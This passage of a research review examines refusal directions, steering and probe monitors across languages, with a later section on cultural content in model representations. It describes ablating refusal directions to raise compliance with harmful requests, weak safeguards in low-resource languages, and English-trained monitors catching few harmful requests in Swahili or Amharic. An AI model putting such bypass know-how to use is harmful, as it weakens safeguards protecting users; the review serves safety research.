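| CAST, its original data | 60.3% | 29.5% |
| CAST, high-resource data and local examples | 51.9% | 18.3% |
| AdaSteer, its original data | 60.9% | 31.5% |
| AdaSteer, high-resource data and local examples | 59.6% | 52.8% |

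With its original data, AdaSteer raised refusal of harmful requests by 17 percentage points but also raised false refusals by about 22 points. Aziz and colleagues' method avoided most of the increase in false refusals, but its success varied by model. In Llama-3.1-8B, the version without local examples reduced refusal of harmful requests from 32.5% to 24.3%, because the classifier's cut-off for high-resource languages did not suit the new languages. Adding local examples raised the rate to 48.0%.

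GPT-4o-mini labelled the answers and agreed with human reviewers on 92.5% of 600 examples. It mistook other answers for refusals more often than the reverse, so the absolute rates may be somewhat too high. The direction also came from ten pooled languages, so these figures don't give the false-refusal rate of a method such as BabelSteering, which uses only English.

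## Low-resource languages: weaker directions and weaker safeguards

The evidence for a universal refusal direction comes mostly from languages with plenty of training text. Of the languages Wang and colleagues tested, Yoruba was the only one in which models answered most harmful requests, and they caution that their findings may not extend to languages with extremely little data. Several studies from 2026 tested such languages. Some found that the English refusal direction still works in them, while others found almost no trace of it.

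### Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) repeated Wang and colleagues' procedure on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with three new languages. On a common 0-to-5 scale of language resources, Belarusian and Thai are at level 3, Yoruba is at level 2, and Bashkir and Tajik are at level 1. Before any intervention, the model complied with 4.9% of harmful requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 61.5% in Yoruba, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik.

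These starting points make the effects of ablation hard to compare. Removing the English direction raised compliance to nearly 100% in all three new languages, but in Tajik that was a rise of only 7 percentage points. Ivanova corrects for this ceiling by dividing the change by the largest rise that was possible:

Δ = (after − before) / (1 − before)

Ablating the English direction raised compliance in Tajik from 0.920 to 0.991, so Δ = 0.071/0.080 = 0.89, meaning the ablation removed 89% of the refusals. The table gives Δ for every pairing.

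| Source of the direction | English requests | Belarusian requests | Bashkir requests | Tajik requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Belarusian | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.13 | 0.56 |
| Bashkir | 0.01 | 0.26 | −1.30 | −0.91 |
| Tajik | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.00 |

Belarusian behaves much like English, both as a source and as a target. Its close relationship to Russian may help, since the two share much of their vocabulary. Tajik is similarly close to Persian, but it uses Cyrillic while Persian uses Arabic script, so the model may not connect the two as easily.

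Ivanova's conclusion that directions from Bashkir and Tajik don't reliably control refusal in any language, including their own, is too strong for Tajik. Removing the Tajik direction raised compliance from 24.7% to 71.9% in Belarusian and from 4.9% to 33.2% in English, and both changes are well outside sampling error. The Tajik direction therefore seems to contain part of the shared one. This partial overlap can matter more in Belarusian than in English if harmful requests produce a weaker signal in Belarusian. Suppose the signal is 3 units in English and 2 in Belarusian, the model refuses above 1.5, and the ablation removes a third of the signal. The model would still refuse the English requests, which keep 2 units, but not the Belarusian ones, which fall to 1.33.

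The correction also exaggerates small or negative changes when compliance is already high. The Bashkir direction's score of −1.30 in Bashkir represents a fall in compliance from 87.9% to 72.2%. The correction divides this 15.7-point fall by the 12.1 points between the starting rate and 100%, although that ceiling doesn't limit a fall. The Belarusian direction's score of 0.13 in Bashkir represents a rise of 1.6 points, which could be chance. With so few refusals left to remove, we can learn little about either language from ablation.

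Adding the English refusal direction lowered compliance with harmful requests from 24.7% to 1% in Belarusian, from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. This shows that the model can refuse in Bashkir and Tajik. Ivanova tested only harmful requests, so some of the drop may come from the model refusing all requests more often.

### Estimating a refusal direction from few refusals

A language in which the model rarely refuses also provides few examples for estimating a refusal direction. Wang and colleagues' procedure keeps only harmful requests that the model tends to refuse and samples 128 of them. Aziz and colleagues' extension of the same dataset has 260 harmful requests per language for this purpose. At Tajik's refusal rate of 8%, only about 21 would remain, and the sampling variance of their mean would be about six times as large as with 128. The actual number may differ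 because the filter uses first-token probabilities rather than the full answer.

The procedure also requires a list of tokens that typically begin refusals in each language. These are the tokens that most often open answers to harmful requests but not to harmless ones. The procedure then picks the direction whose removal makes those openings least likely. If there are hardly any refusals in Tajik, the list may contain the wrong tokens, and the procedure may pick the wrong direction.

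The Bashkir and Tajik directions could therefore fail because they were poorly estimated, even if the model has a good refusal direction for both languages. Ivanova's confidence intervals don't reflect this possibility, because they come from resampling the judgements of the answers, not the requests used to estimate each direction. Split-half agreement would help detect the problem, and it was close to zero for native Yoruba sentiment in one Gemma model.

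The choice of layer adds further uncertainty. At layer 30, where Ivanova compared the languages, the Bashkir and English directions had a cosine of −0.01, but their similarity peaked at around layers 35 to 40. The similarity between the Tajik and English directions peaked at around layers 20 to 25. These peaks may be partly chance, because they come from a search over many layers and token positions. Still, a comparison at layer 30 alone would suggest that the Bashkir and English directions are unrelated.

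### How much of the English signal remains

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, reached a more negative conclusion for Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. They built LoDNA, a dataset of harmful prompts in two versions. Native speakers corrected machine translations to produce the literal version, then rewrote them in wording more natural to local speakers. They then measured how much of the English difference-in-means direction r_E reappeared in each language's own direction r_L:

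retained component = (r_E · r_L) / (r_E · r_E) × 100%

For literal Swahili prompts in Llama-3.1-8B, the dot product of the Swahili and English directions is 4.73 and the squared length of the English direction is 17.32, so the retained component is 4.73/17.32, or 27.3%. This measure equals the cosine between the two directions (0.46) multiplied by the ratio of their lengths (the Swahili direction is 59% as long as the English one). It therefore reflects differences in both angle and length. A language whose direction pointed exactly the same way as the English one but was half as long would retain only 50%.

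| Language | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 2.1% | −7.4% | −1.2% |
| Hausa | −0.6% | −1.6% | 1.0% |
| Swahili | −7.4% | 27.3% | −1.1% |
| Twi | 3.7% | 5.8% | 8.6% |

These values are for literal prompts. The localised versions retained less in 10 of the 12 cases, by at most 3.2 percentage points. Oppong and colleagues conclude from these results that the representation of harm is not fully universal.

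A difference in the data weakens that conclusion. The harmless English prompts came from a collection made for safety research, the Twi ones from a translation corpus, and the Amharic, Hausa and Swahili ones from collections of general instructions. Each direction therefore reflects a difference between two kinds of text as well as the difference between harmful and harmless requests, and the difference in text is not the same for English as for the other languages. Suppose English and another language have the same harm component, of length 1, and the English direction also contains a perpendicular dataset component of length 3. The retained component is then 1/(1 + 9), or 10%, even though the two languages represent harm identically.

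Oppong and colleagues also found cosines of 0.95 to 0.996 between the literal and localised directions. They suggest that the models encode the concepts but don't connect them to refusal. High cosines are expected here, because both directions subtract the same harmless mean and some pairs of prompts are nearly identical. One Swahili pair about a fake bank account differs only in the word for "fake".

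Oppong and colleagues' measure of refusal has a similar weakness. It uses the probability of standard refusal phrases, but a model can refuse in other words. That probability averaged about 1% across the models and languages, which they interpret as a failure to refuse in over 98.8% of cases. The average for Swahili was only about 0.2%, yet native speakers found Llama's refusals comparatively good in Swahili. In one example, Llama declined by explaining that it could not open a bank account.

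### Harmless requests that sound harmful

The results so far compare harmful requests with harmless ones on quite different subjects. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, tested whether this makes harm recognition look better than it is. They trained linear probes on English activations and applied them to nine other languages. The easy test contrasted harmful instructions with everyday ones. The hard test used XSTest, a set of safe prompts that sound dangerous and unsafe prompts written to resemble them. (The paper's methods section calls both groups safe, apparently by mistake.)

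The table shows the AUROC for six of the ten languages.

| Language | Qwen2.5-7B, easy | Qwen2.5-7B, hard | Aya-Expanse-8B, easy | Aya-Expanse-8B, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.989 | 0.995 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 | 0.999 | 0.980 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 | 0.983 | 0.767 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 | 0.977 | 0.804 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 | 0.912 | 0.547 |

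On the hard test, the English probe is still nearly perfect in French, much weaker in Swahili and Telugu, and close to chance in Amharic. Aziz and colleagues also used everyday instructions as their harmless examples, and Balani and Panda argue that this led them to overestimate how well models represent harm in low-resource languages.

The size of the drop is harder to interpret, because the layer changed along with the examples. For each test, Balani and Panda used the layer where the probe worked best in English. In Qwen, this was layer 13 of 28 for the easy test and layer 23 for the hard one. In Aya, it was layer 3 of 32 for the easy test and layer 20 for the hard one. Representations of different languages tend to diverge again in late layers, so part of the drop may come from using a later layer for the hard test. Running both tests at both layers would show how much of the drop is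 due to the layer.

Translation errors could also explain some of the drop. Balani and Panda translated the prompts back into English and measured how closely they matched the originals. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese had similar scores, but in Qwen the AUROC fell by 0.208 in Telugu, 0.039 in Arabic and 0.019 in Vietnamese, so general translation quality doesn't fully explain the drop. But the hard test depends on expressions such as "kill the lights", and back-translation can hide errors in them. If the Telugu version uses the verb for killing a person, it will come back as "kill" and match the original perfectly, even though the Telugu prompt means something different.

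The number of tokens per word explains roughly half of the relationship between a language's resources and its drop in AUROC. With nine languages, neither factor remains statistically significant when the analysis includes both. Hindi is an exception, since Qwen splits its words into about as many tokens as Amharic words, but Hindi's AUROC fell by only 0.069.

### Understanding, recognition and refusal

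A model may answer a harmful request because it doesn't understand the text, doesn't detect the harm, or detects the harm but doesn't refuse. Harmless requests help identify the first case, because a model that can't understand a language should refuse them about as often as harmful ones. Aziz and colleagues' results show large differences between models. They are given here as harmful requests refused, then harmless requests refused.

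| Model | Swahili | Amharic | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.9%, 9.0% | 4.4%, 5.4% | 43.5%, 39.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.6%, 0.8% | 9.8%, 7.0% | 20.8%, 9.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 86.2%, 1.0% | 72.7%, 14.4% | 66.6%, 30.4% |

In Amharic and Yoruba, Qwen's refusals are almost unrelated to whether a request is harmful. Poor comprehension is a likely cause. The native speakers who reviewed the LoDNA outputs found that a Qwen model answered Twi prompts in French, identifying them as Wolof, and answered an Amharic prompt in Chinese. In Swahili, by contrast, Llama rarely refuses harmless requests but fails to refuse most harmful ones, so its comprehension is good enough to distinguish some harmful requests from harmless ones.

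It is hard to tell from a single answer whether a model understood a request. Oppong and colleagues cite a Swahili reply from Mistral as proof that the model understood a harmful request and that its only failure was not refusing. But the reviewer of the same example noted that the model's understanding was limited.

If a model understands a language but doesn't detect harm in it, its activations for harmful and harmless text should overlap. Balani and Panda's Swahili results fit this explanation, though the problems of layer and translation still apply. Their Amharic results fit it too, but the same overlap would appear if the model barely understood Amharic.

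Aziz and colleagues favour the third explanation, and the failures that remained after their steering partly support it. Most of these failures in Qwen, and half in Llama, were harmful requests that their classifier had correctly identified. However, the classifier learned from labelled examples, so it may detect information that the model doesn't use to judge harm. Asking the model in each language whether a request could cause harm would test this more directly. None of these studies combined such a question with tests of comprehension and refusal on the same requests.

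Different explanations probably apply to different languages and models. Gemma works almost as well in Swahili as models do in English, while Qwen seems to fail in Amharic before refusal becomes relevant.

### Which disagreements come from method

The studies differ in nearly every choice that can affect a direction.

| Study | Translation | Token | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Google Translate, with back-translation as a check | template tokens after the request | the one where ablation worked best |
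| Ivanova | Google Translate, checked by a non-native reader | fourth from the end | 30 for comparing directions |
| Oppong and colleagues | Google Translate, corrected by native speakers | last of the input | 16 |
| Aziz and colleagues | extends Wang and colleagues' dataset | last of the input | 10, 15 or 20, by model |
| Balani and Panda | an open translation model | last of the template | 3 to 23, by model and test |

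The sharpest disagreement is between Aziz and colleagues and Oppong and colleagues, who both studied Swahili and Amharic in Qwen2.5-7B, using the last token and adjacent layers (15 and 16). Aziz and colleagues' direction separated harmful from harmless requests far above chance in every low-resource language, while Oppong and colleagues found about −1% of the English signal. Layer and token position can't explain this gap, so the harmful examples are the more likely reason. Aziz and colleagues translated the same everyday instructions into every language, so all the languages shared any contrast in topic or style, which made them look more alike. Oppong and colleagues used different sources, which made the languages look less alike. The true degree of sharing probably lies between the two results.

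Sampling noise could account for much of the difference between Ivanova's Belarusian and Tajik directions. Translation is a particular concern in Bashkir, where Ivanova had the least confidence in the manual check. If a translated request is no longer clearly harmful, answering it isn't a safety failure.

Even basic refusal rates depend on how the answers are judged. Wang and colleagues' figures imply that Gemma-2-9B refused 43% of harmful requests in Yoruba, while Aziz and colleagues report 67% for the same model and dataset. Wang and colleagues translated the answers into English and judged them with a safety classifier, whereas Aziz and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Confused or off-topic answers are common in low-resource languages, and one judge can easily count them as refusals while another counts them as compliance.

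Together, these studies suggest that concept directions can work in low-resource languages, but less reliably than in well-resourced ones. The English refusal direction affects refusal in every low-resource language where researchers have intervened with it, though adding it has a weaker effect than in well-resourced languages. Text in a language where the model rarely refuses may not yield a usable refusal direction. Sentiment steering showed a similar limit, mostly failing in Hausa and Sundanese in two of three models.

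### Consequences for English-trained monitors

Some developers use probes as monitors that flag harmful requests. Balani and Panda's hard test suggests that an English probe can score near-perfectly on an easy test and still not be ready for use in every language. Suppose scores follow normal distributions with equal spread, and the developer resets the cut-off in each language to flag 5% of harmless requests. Given the AUROC values for Qwen2.5-7B, the monitor would then catch about 99% of harmful requests in English, 30% in Swahili and 8% in Amharic. If the developer kept the English cut-off, the number of false alarms would be unpredictable as well.

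A new cut-off can't fix poor ranking, so it is worth checking how well the probe ranks requests in a language before choosing a remedy. The check has to include harmless requests that sound harmful, preferably written by native speakers.

### What developers report

Developers' reports on their 2026 models include little about the languages at greatest risk. *Section 8*, an online summary of part of the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model responded harmlessly to 97.84% of harmful requests, with minimal differences between seven languages: Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. None of these is low-resource. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 notes that output quality varies by language and includes two multilingual capability tests.

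Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* model card reports multilingual safety as a change of 0.11% from Gemini 3 Pro in an automated evaluation. This figure does not show how often the new model fails or in which languages. The academic studies described here cover more vulnerable languages, but only in open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Larger models may handle those languages better.

### Remedies

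Researchers have tried to close the gap by changing a model's weights and by intervening while it runs. Training methods include rewarding a model for consistent behaviour across languages, anchoring other languages to English, and editing small sets of weights. Another approach adds a separate multilingual classifier. Aziz and colleagues' conditional steering needs no retraining, and adding local examples increased the difference between refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests in 17 of 18 combinations of model and language. Results were still poor where the model had started out worst. In Amharic, Qwen's refusals of harmful requests rose from 4.4% to 32.2%, and its refusals of harmless ones from 5.4% to 10.4%.

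Examples from one low-resource language can sometimes replace those from another. Aziz and colleagues added examples from a single language to the classifier's training data, then tested it on that language and on the others. In Gemma, the average F1 score was 0.912 in the same language and 0.908 in the others. In Llama, it was 0.804 in the same language and 0.628 in the others, so training on examples from the tested language mattered much more.

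They also report that steering preserved general ability, measured by multiple-choice questions in Swahili, Amharic, Sinhala and Yoruba. But accuracy without steering was between 23% and 35%, and guessing among the four options gives 25%. Scores this close to chance have little room to fall, so the test could easily have missed any damage. Gemma scored only 28.9% in Swahili, even though it was highly selective in what it refused in that language, which suggests that the test also underestimates what the models understand.

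Balani and Panda propose two further experiments. The first is to extend the tokenizer so that it splits Telugu, Amharic and Swahili words into fewer pieces, then measure whether the English probe improves. The second is to add an English harmfulness direction and repeat the hard test. If this restored the separation in Swahili but not in Amharic, the signal would probably be weak in Swahili and missing in Amharic.

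## Cultural content and language of expression

Using an English direction for another language assumes that the concept has the same content in both. "The city of Chicago is in Canada" is false in every language, but what counts as a normal breakfast varies by culture. Cereal is common in the United States, while rice and soup are traditional in South Korea. If a model's directions for "normal breakfast" differ between English and Korean, the model may represent the same breakfasts differently in the two languages. Or it may represent them identically but have learned that Koreans and Americans eat different things.

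A difference-in-means direction can't distinguish a difference in how a model encodes two languages from a difference in how the examples are labeled. Suppose a model places descriptions of cereal at 1 on some axis and descriptions of rice and soup at −1, in both English and Korean. American labels count cereal as the normal breakfast, so the normal mean minus the unusual mean is 2. Korean labels count rice and soup as normal, so the difference is −2. The cosine between the two directions is −1, although the model encodes every breakfast the same way in both languages. Parallel text wouldn't reveal this disagreement, because translated examples keep their American labels and the cosine would then be 1.

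### Crossing language with country

To separate the two explanations, researchers vary the language of a question independently of the country it asks about. The table shows what each explanation predicts about the model's representation of the breakfast, ignoring the wording of the question.

| Comparison | Only the encoding varies, with language | Only the content varies, with country |
|---|---|---|
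| Breakfast in South Korea, asked in Korean and in English | Different | Same |
| Breakfast in Spain and in Mexico, both asked in Spanish | Same | Different |

Both explanations can hold at once, and they can interact. The activation for a question in language L about country C can be written as

h(L, C) = m_L + k_C + i(L, C)

where m_L is the language mean, k_C is the part that depends on the country, and i(L, C) appears only for that combination. With Korean and English as the languages and South Korea (KR) and the United States (US) as the countries, the interaction is

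[h(Korean, KR) − h(Korean, US)] − [h(English, KR) − h(English, US)]

Subtracting the difference between two countries' representations in one language from the corresponding difference in another language cancels the language means and the country parts. A nonzero result means that the model represents the difference between the countries differently in the two languages. The same subtraction works for accuracy.

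People often ask questions without naming a country. If someone asks in Korean what people eat for breakfast, the language is evidence about where that person lives. A model that answers "rice and soup" in Korean and "cereal" in English may be making a sensible guess both times.

### Language as a clue to the country

Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025), in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, measured how much models use this clue. In their opening example, GPT-4o answered "orange" when asked in Japanese what colour pumpkins are, but "green" when the question mentioned Japan, where most pumpkins are green. In their main test, seven models answered questions with two options, one American and one from Turkey, Russia, France or Bangladesh. In some prompts the language was the only clue, while others began with a sentence such as "I live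 in Turkey".

The explicit–implicit gap is accuracy on English questions that state the country minus accuracy on translated questions that don't. It was 35 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 22 in Gemma 2 27B, and it reached 68 for Bengali in Aya 8B. Adding one local word, such as the name of a dish or a currency, made the gap much smaller. But the two conditions also differ in language, so a model's poor command of Bengali would widen the gap too.

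The paper describes models as often defaulting to English-centric answers, but its detailed results for Gemma 2 9B support a weaker claim. The table gives the percentage of questions for which the model chose the local option. The two middle columns show the effect of steering, described below.

| Country | Language only | Average vector of the other four countries | Country's own vector | Country stated |
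|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | 62.1 | 68.4 | 77.7 | 88.3 |
| France | 59.7 | 63.8 | 67.2 | 89.5 |
| Russia | 55.1 | 69.1 | 74.4 | 85.8 |
| Turkey | 56.0 | 67.8 | 70.1 | 91.3 |
| United States | 59.9 | 66.4 | 74.3 | 89.5 |

The figures in the "language only" column suggest a weak preference for the local option, or a tendency to choose an option by its position, which would give exactly 50% because the researchers averaged over both orders of the options. A strong American default would put the first four figures well below 50%, and English questions would get the American answer far more than 60% of the time.

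The language of a question can affect how well a model answers, even when the question names the country it is about. In *Disentangling Language and Culture for Evaluating Multilingual Large Language Models*, Ying, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested eight models on questions from BLEnD, a collection about everyday topics such as food and sport in many countries. For each of six languages, they used 500 questions about a country or region where people speak it and 500 about the United States, and asked both sets in that language and in English.

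On average, models scored 8.8 points higher on questions about China in Chinese than in English, and 15.7 points higher on questions about Indonesia in Indonesian. On questions about Iran, they scored 0.95 points lower in Persian. They generally scored higher on questions about the United States in English, so the interaction between language and country is larger than the Chinese and Indonesian gains alone suggest. Some of this interaction may come from scoring, because the test compares short answers with a list of accepted ones. An Indonesian breakfast dish, for example, may have one usual name in Indonesian but several possible English translations.

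Most models did best on American content, even in languages other than English. In Spanish, Llama-3-8B scored 74.5% on questions about the United States and 58.9% on questions about Spain. The difference was one percentage point for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

### Cultural steering vectors

Veselovsky and colleagues built the vectors in the table by taking the mean activation at the last token of prompts that state the country and subtracting the mean for the same prompts without that statement. Both sets of prompts are in the same language, so the language mean cancels and the vector mainly represents the country. Vectors built from English prompts also produced more local answers in the other languages. A vector built only from questions about personal names raised the share of local answers to questions about cities from 42.6% to 66.7%.

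They also tried subtracting the activations of English prompts from those of their translations, which gives something close to a language vector, but this worked less well. The result counts against the approach in *DFKI-MLT at SemEval-2026 TASK 7* (2026), which steers with language vectors to reach cultural knowledge, although the two studies used different tasks.

For the "average vector" column, the researchers averaged the vectors from the four countries other than the one they were testing. Local answers increased in every case. In the American row, the average of the vectors from Bangladesh, France, Russia and Turkey raised the share of American answers to English questions, so the vector is unlikely to just favour the non-American option, a possibility the researchers raise. The effect persisted when each option came from a different country. The average vector may therefore push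 the model to answer for whatever place the prompt suggests. Or it may represent only that the user has mentioned a place, which could make the model pay more attention to location.

Steering recovered only part of the benefit of stating the country, but in longer texts it produced more varied stories than stating the country did. Gemma 2 9B wrote 30 stories for each of 24 prompts. Averaged over five languages, the stories' similarity to one another was 0.33 with the language alone, 0.37 with the country stated and 0.34 with steering. A language model also judged the steered stories less stereotyped than those with the country stated, but no readers from the countries concerned checked this.

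Said and Shock (2026), in *Geometric Representations of African Languages*, built country vectors for Nigeria, Ghana, Kenya and South Africa by contrasting English sentences about each country with Western ones. They added the vectors while Gemma 4 31B completed 40 English prompts that named no country. For a prompt about the nickname of "this country's" football team, the model produced Australia's Socceroos without steering and Nigeria's Super Eagles with the Nigerian vector.

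At the best steering strength for each country, 68% to 89% of answers contained content from the intended country, compared with 4% to 8% for random vectors. The best rates were 44% to 62% when answers counted only if both a word list and a language-model judge identified the country. Choosing the strength on the test prompts probably inflated all these figures. The vectors were less specific at lower strength, where the Ghanaian vector produced Nigerian content in 39.1% of answers and Ghanaian content in 38.6%. Said and Shock did not compare steering with naming the country, or test steering in an African language.

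### Neurons and circuits for culture

Steering shows that a country's vector can work in several languages, but not whether the model normally represents culture separately from language. Namazifard and Galke (2025), in *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models*, looked for neurons that respond to a culture but not to its language. They tested four models in English, German, Danish, Chinese, Russian and Persian. They first ran LAPE, the entropy method described earlier, on Wikipedia text to find language neurons. Then they repeated the calculation on proverbs, survey answers, social norms and literature from the six cultures.

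On average, 56.7% of the culture neurons were not also language neurons. Switching off these "pure" culture neurons in Llama-3.1-8B worsened the model's predictions of text from the same culture 76.3% as much as switching off all culture neurons did. It barely affected predictions of text from other cultures.

This design never varies language and country independently. The German material includes survey answers written in German, such as the statement that family is important in the speaker's life. A neuron that responds to personal statements in German, but not to encyclopedia articles, would count as a pure culture neuron. English text about German breakfasts, or German text about Austrian ones, would test whether the neuron responds to culture.

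Namazifard and Galke also report that no culture neuron was common to all six cultures. Their selection method nearly guarantees this, because it keeps only the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy, and a neuron equally active for all six cultures has the highest possible entropy (log 6, or 1.79). The result therefore doesn't conflict with the finding that the average vector worked for every country.

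Cho, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Language over Content*, did cross the two factors. They asked Gemma 2 2B 50 BLEnD questions about seven countries, in the language of each country, counting varieties such as British and American English separately. To trace the model's computation, they used transcoders, networks that approximate a feed-forward layer with a few interpretable features. This gave them a graph of connected features for each question. If a_e and b_e are the strengths of connection e in two graphs, each scaled to add up to 1, then

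overlap = Σ min(a_e, b_e) / Σ max(a_e, b_e)

The overlap was 0.01 to 0.03 for questions about one country asked in two languages, such as English and Korean, and 0.04 to 0.60 for questions about two countries asked in one language. Cho and colleagues conclude that language affects the model's internal paths more than culture does.

Wording could explain much of this. Two English questions about breakfast differ only in the country's name, while an English question and its Korean translation share almost no tokens. The study has no baseline of translated questions without cultural content. Even within one language, the results seem to depend on the number of words in the countries' names. In American English, the overlap was 0.30 to 0.56 when both names had two words, like South Korea and the United States, or both had one, like Spain and China, and 0.15 to 0.19 for every mixed pair.

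Culture does not easily explain why Spain and China overlapped far more (0.43) than South Korea and China (0.17). An extra word moves all later tokens by one position, and the measure may count the same feature at a new position as a different one. A similar effect might explain why questions in Korean about the two Koreas overlapped so little (0.10 or less), which Cho and colleagues do not explain.

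A small overlap between languages is also compatible with vectors that work across them, because overall similarity is a poor guide to any one direction, as in the earlier example of English and Arabic claims. If the language part of an activation is ten times as long as a country part that all languages share, the language part mostly determines the overall similarity, but a vector along the country part would still work equally well in every language. Cho and colleagues did not intervene on the features they found, so their results don't rule out vectors that work across languages.

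Ying and colleagues' neuron analysis suggests that the separation isn't complete. In two models, they compared the most active neurons for each question in English and in another language. Where the other language gave better answers, the share of these neurons active only in that language was usually higher for questions about the local country, though Spanish was an exception. They did not ablate these neurons separately, so the neurons may reflect local vocabulary rather than cultural knowledge.

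### How a model settles on a country

A model can also identify some countries earlier than others. In *CulTrace*, Yu, Arora and colleagues (2026) asked three models questions in English about ten countries, so language could not cause differences between countries. For each layer, they trained a second language model to describe the first model's activations in words. The descriptions usually mentioned the topic of the question first, then the country, then the answer.

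In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, the right country first appeared in the descriptions at layer 12.8 on average for China, 13.2 for the United States and 21.9 for Algeria. Before that, the descriptions often contained a wider region, such as North Africa, or a default country, which was Japan in Llama and the United States in Gemma 3 4B. For a question about snacks in South Korean shopping malls, Japan appeared at layers 10 to 14 and Korea from layer 18.

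When an activation is unclear, the describing model might name Japan because of its own biases. As a check, Yu and colleagues showed that its descriptions matched the answering model's later explanations better than descriptions of unrelated science questions did. The activations therefore contain relevant information, but some of the wrong countries may still come from the describing model.

If this timing is right, Llama would usually have identified China but not Algeria by layer 15. A direction for "normal breakfast" built from Algerian examples could look weak at that layer even if every example were in English. Comparing Chinese text about China with Arabic text about Algeria there would make a difference between countries look like a difference between languages.

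The studies find cultural content at somewhat different depths. When Veselovsky and colleagues copied activations between prompts, the local answer became more likely from about layer 23 to layer 30 of Gemma 2 9B's 42 layers. The layer ranges in both studies lie around or just beyond the middle of the network, while Namazifard and Galke found most culture neurons in the upper layers. Counting neurons that respond to a culture's text also includes neurons that help produce that culture's characteristic words, which would shift the result toward later layers.

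### Africa against the West

Said and Shock also compared a cultural contrast across languages while keeping the content fixed. The comparison used 1,628 English sentences about cities, languages, foods and landmarks, half about African ones and half about Western ones. A language model translated the sentences into nine African languages, Danish, Finnish and Quechua. In each language, the Africa-against-West direction is the difference in means between the African and Western sentences.

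At layer 19 of Gemma 4 31B's 60 layers, the directions for pairs of African languages had an average cosine of 0.746, compared with 0.345 for pairs of an African language and one of the other three languages. At the last layer, these averages were 0.821 and 0.742. The cosine with the English direction at layer 19 was 0.90 for Danish, 0.59 for Amharic and 0.10 for Zulu.

Language family also mattered. Yoruba, Igbo and Hausa are all major languages of Nigeria, but only Yoruba and Igbo are related to each other. The Yoruba and Igbo directions were more similar to each other than to the Hausa direction at eleven of the twelve layers measured. At layer 19 this difference was about 0.08, much smaller than the regional difference of 0.40.

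Because the sentences are translations, the regional pattern can't come from speakers saying different things about Africa. The model might associate each language with its own region and so represent African places differently in Hausa than in Danish. A simpler possibility is that "London" stands out as a foreign name in Hausa text, and "Bamako" in Danish text. A component for foreign names would then point towards the West in Hausa and towards Africa in Danish, which would lower the cosine between the two languages' directions.

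Said and Shock averaged activations over all tokens, so differences in name length could also contribute. They report no independent check of the translations. They also did not steer with the regional directions, so it is unknown whether the model uses those directions.

### One country's standard in every language

Making languages more alike inside a model can remove differences that users need. Han, Agrawal and Briakou (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-lingual Alignment*, give the example of the emergency number, which is not 911 everywhere. They applied four alignment methods to a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model in six languages. One test covered academic knowledge, where the answer should be the same in every language. The other used BLEnD questions with the country's name removed, so the model had to infer the country from the language.

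All four methods generally improved the academic scores and lowered the local ones. A method that trains the model to prefer answers in the user's language raised academic accuracy by 1.9 points and lowered local accuracy by 3.4. Han and colleagues then steered the middle layers for shared knowledge and the deeper layers for local answers. This improved both scores but did not entirely remove the conflict between them.

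The local test uses language as a substitute for country, which works poorly where many countries share a language. It treats Spain as the right country for every question in Spanish, so a model that described a Mexican breakfast to a Mexican user would lose points.

When a model's answer changes with the prompt's language, *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) attributes this to failures in the final step, where the model turns shared concepts into the output language. That explanation fits a question such as what the capital of Canada is, but not a question about breakfast that doesn't name a country.

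The same distinction applies to probes. If a developer trains an English probe to recognise unusual breakfasts and the direction transfers perfectly to Korean, the probe will flag rice and soup in both languages. Its AUROC on translated test data would be 1 with American labels but could be 0 with Korean labels. Refusal raises the same problem wherever laws differ, such as those on distilling alcohol at home. The localised harmful prompts described earlier don't test this, because they changed how requests were worded but not which ones counted as harmful.

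Labelling the same translated examples twice would help show whether the directions differ between languages because the model encodes the content differently or because speakers apply different standards. An experimenter would first keep the original labels in both languages, so that any difference between the directions comes from encoding, translation or noise. Local speakers would then label the examples by their own norms. If the directions match under the original labels but diverge under the local ones, the model represents the content similarly in both languages and the standards differ. In that case, aligning the languages further would not help, and a monitor would need local labels.
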